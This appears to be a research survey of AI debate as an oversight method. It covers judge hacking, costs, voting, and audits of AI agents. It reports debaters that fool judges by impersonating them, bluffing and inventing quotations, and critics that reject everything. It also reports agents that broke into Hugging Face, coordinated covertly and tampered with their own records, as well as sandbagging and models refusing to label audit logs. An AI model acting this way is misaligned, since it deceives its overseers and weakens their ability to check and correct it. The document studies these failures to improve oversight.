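In the baseline, Alice learned to persuade the judge to agree with her. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments on her own work, written as if she were the judge or Bob. In one problem, letters 1 to 9 arrive in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter in the pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and Alice had to work out how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The correct answer is 704, which allows for letter 9 being typed before lunch or arriving after some of the others are done. Alice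 assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. Her solution included imaginary approval from both Bob and the judge and the words "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge went through the same reasoning and accepted it.

To track this, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers throughout training. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate whenever Alice does. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

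MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of sound answers the judge accepts, TN the number of faulty answers it rejects, FP the number of faulty answers it accepts, and FN the number of sound answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. For example, a judge that accepts 650 of 700 sound answers and 200 of 300 faulty ones is right 75% of the time but scores only 0.34. The coefficient fell steadily during training in the baseline but stayed level for much longer with debate.

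Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling. After its peak, the baseline's accuracy fell, while accuracy with debate stayed roughly level. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra two points, since a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

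The 45% is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The debaters also learned more slowly than the baseline. Two-player training was only stable at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking, and a baseline slowed in the same ways would help to test this. There is some evidence, though, that the debaters had finished learning. When Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training, Bob seemed to stop improving about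 a quarter of the way through and Alice at about 40%, when her accuracy also levelled off.

Some of Bob's critiques exposed real errors, as debate is supposed to do. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, which she treated as the solutions of a cubic equation. She relied on a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for three real solutions. Bob replied, in fewer than 100 words, that at her supposed minimum the equation has only one real solution, so the expression can never take that value. The judge ruled against Alice.

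### A weaker judge and debaters told to mislead

To test debate with a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. The baseline hacked this judge faster, and debate with a single critique protected it less well than it had protected the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal, in which Alice answers Bob, brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

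This is probably the best evidence so far that a longer exchange can make up for a weaker judge, at least in training. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts of untrained debaters, but did not conclude that rebuttals are useless for training. The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures, because Bob often bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution or accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice used her rebuttals to attack Bob in capital letters.

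In another test, the prompt instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and end with a wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote in one solution that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she increasingly ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because it was easier to win with a correct solution. Her peak accuracy came close to that of a normally prompted Alice.

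Alice also dropped the instruction in the baseline without Bob, so that can't be attributed to debate. Debate's advantage was again a higher peak and a more robust judge. When the prompts told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Alice still reached roughly the usual accuracy, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to train away, and a model that had acquired a goal of its own might behave differently. The two debaters might even cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues hope to begin with a model that doesn't do this and to give it no reason to start.

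### Critics that attack everything

All the debate runs above limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because her rewards give her nothing to learn from if Bob wins 8–0 against good and bad solutions alike.

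Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. Bob could still reason in private for as long as he liked. The three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A drawback is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

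The standard prompt asked Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But agreeing with Alice earned him nothing if the judge agreed too, and by the end he rarely conceded. A prompt that told him instead to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to hack the judge in debate training unless the rules restrict them.

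Bob has been compared to a defence attorney, who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. Training Bob this way is reasonable if the developer discards Bob afterwards, but someone who keeps Bob to check finished answers would get a critic trained to object to everything. Alice and Bob also share the same weights, so the model released as Alice has had a lot of practice at bluffing. It isn't clear whether this practice carries over to ordinary use. Using separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

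Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critics behaved worse. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the longer of their two formats, the critic spoke before and after the proposer's rebuttal. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model or, in some runs, Qwen3 itself.

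The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer format, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and attacked the solution only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge began to reject many correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the Llama judge it rose further than when the proposer trained without a critic. This can happen because the proposer's reward depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and a harsher critic lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. If 70% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 72% to 48%. But the judge is still 20 percentage points more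 likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so the proposer has the same incentive to solve the problem. The judge would be useless for checking finished answers, because it would reject 70% of the correct ones.

These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. They suggest penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead to subtler tricks.

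Another remedy is to check the objection itself. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has to name one specific thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external tool tests it. If the tool confirms the error, the critic gets 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore gains nothing by writing in capital letters. With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct after this training. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. The critic was also more useful when it trained alongside the writer than when it stayed fixed. This seems the most robust way to keep critics honest, but it requires a reliable tool, and debate is most needed for tasks that lack one.

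### Choosing among many drafts

Training runs are expensive, so researchers want to know in advance whether a set of debate rules is worth training with. In July 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-N selection as a substitute for training. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Like training, it favours responses the judge rates highly, but it leaves the model unchanged.

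For each question, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the answer was correct after each exchange. From these scores the researchers could calculate the effect of different amounts of selection without generating any more text. Leaving out the rebuttals, the calculation for each question has four steps:

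1. For each answer, weight the critiques as if the critic drew m of them and used the most damaging one.
2. Average the judge's scores with these weights.
3. Weight the answers as if the proposer drew n of them and kept the one with the highest average.
4. Add up the weights of the correct answers, which gives the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

Best-of-n selects the judge's r-th worst answer out of N with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 answers and n = 10, it selects the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

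The experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, all of which Sonnet sometimes got right, but in no more than 60% of its attempts. When the group selected answers using the judge alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming questions, where the judge preferred wrong answers. Adding a critic fixed this and generally improved accuracy, but using the most damaging of ten critiques was no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals made essentially no difference.

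This result is awkward for debate, since a stronger opponent in self-play is supposed to keep the other side honest, but there are reasons not to read too much into it. The estimates become noisier as the selection becomes stricter, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Sonnet also had to write without reasoning first, to save money. Some critiques raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge good reason to doubt the real one too.

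Averages also hide differences between questions. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, mostly because the chosen critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One faulty program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 as the answer and called the match accidental, and the judge still put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4 as the answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

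The correct number is 5. The walker takes one step to the end of an arm, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the end of the other arm. The critique was right about the program but made an error in its own calculation, and the judge accepted it anyway. This judge had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to check the calculation. The example suggests that selection partly favoured critiques that looked precise, which helps when the program is wrong.

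A follow-up by Arcadia Alignment offers another explanation for the missing benefit. The "ordinary" critic in the comparison was an average over all 50 critiques of an answer, and this averaging accounted for most of the improvement. Picking the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. A training run that gives each solution a single critique would not benefit from this averaging.

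### Whether these results conflict

In all three recent experiments, the model gave better answers with a critic than without one, at least on some tasks and with a weak enough judge. The researchers disagree about whether the critic also needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues report that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary experiments, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the model is essential. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic was enough.

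The most likely explanation is optimisation pressure. The best of ten drafts is still something the original model might well have written, but through training a proposer can learn a trick, such as impersonating the judge, and use it on every problem. An untrained critic may therefore cope with the best of ten drafts but fail against a proposer that has spent thousands of debates learning to get past it. The researchers at Arcadia also suggest this explanation, and they plan to compare their method with full training runs. However, Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics got only a preliminary test, so the case for training the critic isn't strong either.

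Task difficulty probably explains some of the difference between Google DeepMind's critics and those of Wells and colleagues. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict how long it could think. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of its debates, and to do better it has to attack correct solutions. Google DeepMind's problems were harder, and more than a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at peak accuracy, so a critic could win more debates by looking for real errors. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also hacked the judge in Google DeepMind's experiment until he had a word limit.

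Weaker judges gave in faster in both experiments, and even a well-meaning critic may find it hard to persuade a weak judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with access to the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy.

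Training can also fail to produce sound arguments, as it did with Guan and Hou's prover and estimator. Someone planning a run could first test whether an untrained critic with best-of-N helps on a few dozen questions. Training the critic seems worth the added instability once the proposer starts getting wrong answers past the untrained critic.

### Signs of judge hacking during a run

Either debater can hack the judge. A proposer that does so causes missed faults, and a critic causes false alarms. Several things can reveal it:

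- Alice's reward rises while her accuracy on problems with known answers stays flat or falls. In an experiment with small Qwen models on school mathematics, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.
- The judge's correlation with the truth declines. The rate of decline may matter more than the level. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge started lower, but with a rebuttal its correlation fell no faster than the normal judge's did with a single critique, and Alice's accuracy held up almost as well.
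- One side wins nearly every debate.
- Critiques keep getting longer, or they press against the word limit.
- The critic stops conceding even when the solution is known to be sound. This is a weak sign by itself, because it also happened in Google DeepMind's successful runs.
- The debaters address the judge directly, write in its voice, use capital letters for emphasis, invent quotations or declare the problem flawed.
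- The judge writes less. In the baseline, its responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less.
- The debaters become more persuasive to the judge they trained with but not to another one. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under their own judge with those under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants.

Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to one, so a steady win rate may mean that both debaters are improving or that neither is. Matching each against older versions of the other, as Kenton and colleagues did, shows which is the case.

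Similar rewards on training problems and new ones usually suggest that a model has learned something general, but it may have learned how to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between rewards on training and new problems when a judge gave the rewards than when the rewards depended on correct answers. Their explanation is that a trick which fools the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Hacking that works on a few problems could therefore affect the model's behaviour on all the others.

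The clearest signs require problems with known answers, which the developer should keep out of training. About 1,000 such problems are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 74% to 70% between two points in a training run, assuming the two measurements are independent. For work without an answer key, experts would have to label a fresh sample as the model changes.

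## What can run in parallel, how long it takes and what it costs

Running 1,000 debates at once produces the verdicts much sooner than running them in sequence, but it costs about the same, because the cost depends almost entirely on how much text the models read and write. The more of the work that has to wait for other work, the less time running debates in parallel saves.

### What has to wait

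Debates about a batch of 100,000 answers don't depend on each other's results, so in principle they could all run at the same time. But within each debate, a speaker can't reply until the opponent has finished.

| Work | Can it run at once? |
|---|---|
| Debates on different answers | Yes |
| Repeated debates on one answer | Yes |
| Several verdicts on one debate | Yes, once the debate is over |
| Checks of separate subclaims | Yes, if none depends on the result of another |
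| Speeches that reply to each other | No |
| Successive training updates | No, since each starts from the model that the last one produced |
| One person's reading | No, though several people can share the pile |

Subclaims are the least clear case for parallel checking. In the expense example, 10,000 copies of a model could rule on the 10,000 claims at the same time. But if the rules cap what each employee may spend on dinners in a year, the ruling on a December dinner depends on the rulings on that employee's earlier dinners.

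Speaking order also affects how long a debate takes. A three-round debate has six sequential steps if the two debaters alternate and three if they speak simultaneously. The 2024 tests on nine datasets showed no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats, so simultaneous speeches are an easy way to save time.

Training has more steps that must run one after another. In a run with 100 updates and 500 debates per update, the 500 debates can run in parallel, but the update can't start until the slowest one finishes. Even with unlimited hardware, the run takes at least as long as 100 debates in a row, plus the time for the updates.

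Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment used a search tree of 50 solutions, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals for each question, which took about 52,500 calls. With enough capacity to run each stage in parallel, the tree takes as long as a single solution with one critique and one rebuttal, or three calls in sequence, but it costs about 17,500 times as much. The cost was roughly $500 per question, just under one cent per call.

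The number of calls grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. A fourth turn with 20 replies to each rebuttal would add a million calls, or nearly $10,000 per question at the same price. Even the three-level tree would cost about $50 million for 100,000 answers. The tree is a research tool for comparing debate rules, and checking a finished answer requires only one path through it.

### The cost of one answer

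Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and a model's hidden reasoning counts as writing. For a debate with alternating speeches about an existing answer, the cost is:

Debaters = n × [L + (n − 1) × s/2] × a + n × (s + h) × b

Judge = v × [(L + n × s) × c + g × d]

Cost per answer = R × (debaters + judge)

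The symbols stand for the following:

- L is the length of the question and answer together, in tokens.
- n is the number of speeches, s the length of each and h the hidden reasoning before it.
- v is the number of verdicts on each debate, and g is how much the judge writes for each.
- a and b are the debaters' prices for reading and writing a token, and c and d are the judge's.
- R is the number of times the whole debate runs.

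The term (n − 1) × s/2 covers rereading earlier speeches. The second speaker reads one, the third reads two, and so on, so the total rereading grows with the square of the number of speeches. It is small in a short debate. But with 20 speeches of 1,000 tokens each, the debaters would read 190,000 tokens of earlier speeches, compared with 40,000 tokens for reading a 2,000-token question and answer 20 times.

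For the batch of 100,000, suppose the question and answer take up 2,000 tokens and each speech takes up 300, or about 225 words. Suppose also that each debater reasons for 2,000 tokens before speaking and the judge writes 2,000 tokens per verdict. Assume the debater costs $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written, and the weaker judge costs a fifth as much. At the debater's prices, a call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 900 without hidden reasoning costs just under one cent, which matches Arcadia Alignment's bill.

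| | Lone judge | One critique, then judge | Three rounds, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 8,600 | 36,100 |
| Cost per answer | 0.36 cents | 2.4 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Cost of the batch | $360 | $2,400 | $13,200 |
| Wait for one verdict | 20 seconds | 43 seconds | 158 seconds |

If each model writes 100 tokens per second, the 100,000 three-round debates would take six months to run one at a time. With 1,000 running at once, all of them would take about four and a half hours. The total cost would be $13,200 either way.

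Token prices differ greatly between models and change often, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. A check with a critique costs nearly seven times as much as one with a judge alone, and three full rounds cost five and a half times as much as the check with a critique. The debaters' hidden reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the three-round cost. Cutting that reasoning would save money, but it may make the critiques less convincing, as it seems to have done in Arcadia Alignment's experiment.

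Arcadia Alignment used Anthropic's batch service, which charges less than the normal service because Anthropic decides when to run the requests. If each batch comes back within a day, a judge working without debaters can finish the 100,000 answers in a day. Debates with six alternating speeches need seven batches in a row, six for the speeches and one for the verdicts, so they could take a week.

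### What to spend more on

Long answers raise the figures in every column of the table, because every speaker has to read the answer again. If the question and answer take up 50,000 tokens, as a large code change might, the three options cost about $1,800, $11,000 and $58,000. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, which would lower these costs, most of all for the three-round debate.

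Extra verdicts are cheap by comparison. Eight verdicts from a lone judge would cost $2,900 for the original batch, slightly more than a critique and a single verdict. For an audit, comparing these two options is fairer than comparing a critique and verdict with just one verdict from a lone judge, because the budgets are similar.

A developer could instead spend the money on letting the proposer think for longer. Arcadia Alignment gave Sonnet a thinking budget as long as its longest debate and compared the results with debate. Debate led to better answers on programming questions and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs in Lean. When extra thinking helps more, a critic is a poor use of tokens, at least if the aim is to get better answers and not to find out which ones are wrong.

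More rounds are harder to justify. Elasky and colleagues recommend a single critique as the cheaper method, and Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they trained with the weakened judge. At the assumed prices, a rebuttal costs about 2.1 cents per answer, while switching to a better judge that is as expensive as the debater adds only 1.5 cents. A rebuttal makes more sense when no stronger judge is available or when the developer doesn't trust the stronger models to judge.

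Repeating debates multiplies their cost. Running the three-round debate five times per answer would cost $66,000 for the batch, and how much reliability the extra runs add depends on how independent their errors are. The example of Li and colleagues' random-sampling protocol uses 293 debates per answer. At 13.2 cents per debate, that would cost $39 per answer, or $3.9 million for the batch, before paying any human judges.

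### What METR paid for AI readers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

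The three investigators could not read all this in their six days at OpenAI, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents often worked in large trees, with one agent managing many others. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the message board and repeated analyses of the same material.

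This was not a debate, and no agent had the job of attacking another's findings. The cost is still a useful check on the low estimates above, which assume short answers. At $300 each, checking 100,000 such transcripts would cost $30 million.

Providers cap the number of tokens a customer can use per minute, which also limited how much work the investigators could run in parallel. METR's first limit was 40 million, which OpenAI raised to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, reading them all once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The 100,000 three-round debates in the example use 3.6 billion tokens, so they would take at least 90 minutes at the first limit and nine at the last. METR describes its limits as unusually high. A customer limited to one million tokens per minute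 would wait two and a half days for the same debates, however many its software could start at once.

Some calls don't return anything usable. METR had trouble with filters that stop the model from handling material about cyberattacks until OpenAI gave the team access without them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), a separate test of AI auditors, left out Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 because both refused to label the agents' logs. A small trial with real material is worth running before a large batch, since even a 5% refusal rate would leave 5,000 of 100,000 answers unchecked.

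Once agents sped up the reading, human review became the bottleneck. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which METR found hard to understand and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were slow because a message or a fragment of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. In practice, the investigators had to accept much of what the agents reported.

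They did catch some errors. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol classifiers searched all the transcripts for signs that an agent had tampered with its own record. The search found 96 cases but missed several others, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board. METR expects other mistakes remain.

### The price of a person's time

At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, five minutes of a person's time costs $5. The whole batch would take 8,300 hours and cost $500,000, about 200 times as much as critiques and verdicts from models. Twenty reviewers would need more than ten weeks to finish it. Hiring more people would shorten the wait but not lower the total cost, and the same is true of running more models in parallel.

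If models check everything and people review only the 2% of answers the judge is least certain about, the human work drops to 167 hours and $10,000. Twenty reviewers could finish it in just over a working day. With one critique per answer, the whole check costs about $12,400, four fifths of which pays for the human review.

Going from one critique to three rounds costs an extra $10,800, which is more than the $10,000 that would be saved if the longer debates made human review completely unnecessary. The extra rounds therefore have to catch more faults to pay for themselves. If each missed fault costs $100 to put right later, they break even when they catch 108 additional faults, about one in every 900 answers. Most audits would not check enough answers to detect such a small improvement.

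The 2% may be optimistic. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent logs that people had already labelled. With false alarms on 5% of the harmless logs, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. If nearly all of the 100,000 answers are sound, a 5% false-alarm rate would send close to 5,000 sound answers to people for checking. Checking those alone would take more than 400 hours and cost $25,000.

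The estimated time per case may also be too low. The judge sends people the cases it finds hardest, and these will probably take longer to review than typical answers. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 2% of the batch costs $40,000.

### Why 23 bits are not 23 minutes

In theory, the judge has to read very little of each debate. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read from the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict. A form of the cross-examination used in the expense example keeps this number low.

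Take a computation with a million steps, each of which combines two earlier yes-or-no values into a new one. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. If Bob disagrees, he writes down the number of one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads this number. It takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
4. The judge looks up three of the values, namely the result of the disputed step and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

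The total is 23 bits. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits for a computation with m steps, so 33 bits are enough for a billion steps. There is little room for improvement, because if the answer depends on every one of the n bits in the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who picks bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time can lower that minimum by at most about three bits.

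The same approach works for the harder problems in PSPACE, where writing out the whole computation would take too long. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Then Alice writes out every step the judge would take to decide who won, and Bob disputes one of those steps. The paper's conclusion mentions around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is a bit low for this method, because the number of queries depends on how long the debate takes to judge. If judging takes n² steps for a question of n bits, the bound for a million bits is 43 queries.

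The number of bits is a poor guide to how much time a person needs. Twenty of the 23 are only an address, which software could follow. The other three are easy to check because each step in the theorem is a simple logical operation. In the expense example, a ruling on a client dinner is a single bit, but reaching it could take ten minutes if the judge has to call the employee. A ruling on a disputed statistical assumption in a research paper could take days.

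The theorem also concerns one debate at a time. It shows that the human work per debate grows little as the answer gets longer, but the total work still grows in proportion to the number of answers. If each of 100,000 debates ends in one disputed step that takes a person five minutes to settle, the total is again 8,300 hours.

Running the models can become very expensive, because query complexity doesn't count what the debaters write. If Alice needs ten tokens for each of a million steps, writing them costs $75 at the assumed prices, and having Bob read them costs another $15. The batch would cost $9 million.

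The paper's second method avoids writing everything out. The debaters start from the final result and take turns choosing which input to trace back, until they reach a bit of the question that the judge can look up. The judge reads at most one bit more than the number of layers in the computation. This works well if a million steps form a tree with 20 layers, but if every step depends on the one before it, there are a million layers and the first method is much better for the judge.

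Both methods assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper's open questions include whether debates between real language models need as few queries and what happens when the judge is itself a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

### Narrower tasks instead of more turns

Money for extra speeches could instead pay for more agents with smaller jobs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a simple model of when splitting a task helps. An AI agent tends to make more mistakes as the text it must track gets longer, which is a reason to give each agent a short piece. But if later agents rely on summaries from earlier ones, some information is lost at every handoff.

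They illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, where each transaction adds 400 tokens to the text. With the numbers they chose, the chance of an error is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent adds roughly a 2% chance of failure. For agents that each handle five transactions, the model gives these results:

| | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
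|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting 20 transactions right | 57% | 71% |
| Chance of getting 100 transactions right | 0.002% | 16% |
| Tokens read for 100 transactions | 2.1 million | 250,000 |

The last row assumes that an agent rereads its whole text at every step, at full price. Under that assumption, splitting the ledger costs less than an eighth as much. It is also more reliable, but neither approach is reliable enough for a ledger of 100 transactions.

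Anchan and Sen also ran a real version of the task with one language model. They measured how quickly errors increased and how much each handoff lost, and calculated from these that splitting should start to help at ten transactions. Splitting helped at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They tried no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't test the predicted turning point.

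These agents still work one after another, because each needs its predecessor's summary. Agents can all run at the same time only if none needs another's results, as when several investigators search the same material for different problems. However, these investigators might miss a fault that becomes visible only when someone combines two of their findings.

In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues posted *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a report on unfinished work that compares this approach with debate. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test that draws on nine AI safety papers. The judge sees the code for a research project and must decide whether it is the original or a subtly altered version. People do poorly at this task. It is closer to the intended use of debate than competition mathematics is, since developers may soon need to check large amounts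 of AI-written research.

Debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge. The researchers then ran a swarm of agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised AUROC by about 0.09 compared with the lone judge, but the difference was within the margin of error and may be due to chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a gain of 0.09 means ranking about nine more pairs in every hundred correctly.

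The result is too uncertain to show that investigators work better than debaters, but investigators are faster. At the prices and lengths assumed for the batch, six investigators who each write one short report cost 12.6 cents per answer including the verdict, slightly less than the six speeches of a three-round debate. The verdict comes after 43 seconds instead of 158. Someone with the budget for three rounds should therefore also include six parallel investigators in the audit and see which method catches more faults.

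## Pooling repeated debates and several judges

Another way to spend money on checking an answer is to run the same debate several times and take a vote. A vote over ten debates is usually more trustworthy than one debate, but much less trustworthy than a vote over ten independent opinions. For some answers, repeating the debate only makes a wrong verdict look more certain.

### Luck and blind spots

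A judge may accept a program that has a bug because the judge is a language model, which picks its words partly at random. On a second reading, the same judge might have tried a different test case and rejected the program. The debate may also have gone badly, for instance because the critic happened to choose a weak example. Or the judge may have a systematic error, like the one about client dinners, that makes it accept this program every time.

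Averaging several verdicts on one transcript reduces the random variation from sampling the judge. Repeating the whole debate also reduces the variation in how the debate goes, but neither method removes a blind spot that persists across runs.

### The arithmetic of voting

If five verdicts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

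10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

Now suppose that half of the time all five verdicts share one outcome, which is right 80% of the time, and that they are independent otherwise. The majority is then right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94.2% = 87.1% of the time. Adding more verdicts improves accuracy only in the independent half, so the majority's accuracy can't exceed 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%.

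The effective number of votes summarises this loss. It is the number of fully independent votes that a set of correlated verdicts is worth, and the formula comes from survey research:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of verdicts, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two verdicts. ρ is 0 if verdicts err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five verdicts are worth 1.7 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or two.

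A tester who repeats debates to find a judge's systematic errors can also measure how much each source of error contributes, by taking several verdicts on each debate. Say the judge is wrong 20% of the time. If each verdict counts as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose two verdicts on the same debate disagree 12% of the time, and two verdicts from different debates on the same answer disagree 20% of the time. Half of each disagreement rate is a variance, so the judge's sampling contributes 0.06 and the luck of the debate another 0.04. The remaining 0.06 comes from differences between answers, which recur however often the tester repeats the debate. For R debates with v verdicts each:

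Variance of the average = 0.06 + 0.04/R + 0.06/(R × v)

| | Variance | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One debate, one verdict | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| One debate, ten verdicts | 0.106 | 1.5 |
| Ten debates, one verdict each | 0.070 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited debates | 0.060 | 2.7 |

The effective number measures how much noise the vote removes, but not whether the majority is right. For example, a judge might err 10% of the time on 80 out of every 100 answers and 60% of the time on the other 20. Its overall accuracy is again 80%. A majority vote over five debates raises this to 86%, but adding more debates lowers it, to about 80% with 101 debates. Accuracy falls because the judge is wrong more often than right on the 20 difficult answers, so a larger vote is more likely to get them wrong.

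The correlation between errors in this example is 0.25. The correlation would be the same if all the verdicts shared one outcome a quarter of the time and were independent otherwise, but a large vote would then be right 95% of the time. A tester therefore can't judge from the correlation alone how far to trust a vote, and also has to compare the majority's verdicts with known answers.

### Nine judges worth two votes

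*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

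The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On two other collections of text, and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even though some used the correct labels to set the weights.

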